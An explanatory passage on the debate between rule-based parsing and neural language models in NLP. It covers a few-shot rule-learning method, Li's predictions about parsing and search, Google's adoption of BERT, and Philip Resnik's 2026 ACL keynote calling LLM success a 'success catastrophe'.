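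The method starts from a few examples. An analyst of company reports might mark the sentence "Net profit rose 12 percent". A deep parser turns it into a logical structure, and the program makes a rule from that structure. At first the rule matches little except the original sentence. The program then loosens it in controlled ways, such as accepting related words like "increased" or dropping conditions on the surrounding text. The analyst checks the results and repeats the process. DataFunTalk reports high precision for little manual effort, but gives no figures. The speaker expected rules and neural networks to coexist for a long time and become more closely connected, for instance by converting parse structures into the lists of numbers that a network processes.

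The large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and generate language, made this look much less necessary. Zhan had worked on rule-based translation himself, but in *语言学研究融入 AI 的三种方式* (2024) he judges that neural AI has moved ahead. He writes that loading linguistic knowledge into computers worked poorly because people could supply only a limited amount, which did not cover what real use required. He adds that there is still no good answer to where the rule-based approach should get its knowledge.

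Li was right about the three myths. An LLM does split its input into pieces, called tokens, but frequency largely determines what they are, and the same procedure works for English and Chinese. LLMs do not need a tagger to assign parts of speech beforehand, and their development did not have to wait for a new theory of Chinese grammar. But they also do not need the hand-written grammar and separate parser that Li had assumed would replace these things.

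His one clear forecast in the dispute was also only partly right. He told G that no big search company was yet using parsing and "deep NLP", but that they would, and that it was "only a time issue". He set no date, which makes the forecast hard to disprove. In October 2019 Google announced that its search engine had begun to use BERT, a neural language model, to interpret queries, and that this would affect about one in ten English searches in the United States. BERT takes account of how the words in a query relate to one another, so that "to" and "for" can change the results. Li was right that search engines would move beyond matching keywords. But BERT learned from raw text and does not produce a parse tree, so he was wrong about the method, in which he had a professional stake.

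The computational linguist Philip Resnik made a new form of Church's complaint on 5 July 2026, in a keynote address to the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. In his summary, which appears in Language Log's *Phil Resnik's ACL keynote*, he calls the commercial success of LLMs a "success catastrophe" that has thrown the research community out of balance. Among other things, he wants the community to strike a better balance in how it uses what earlier generations learned.
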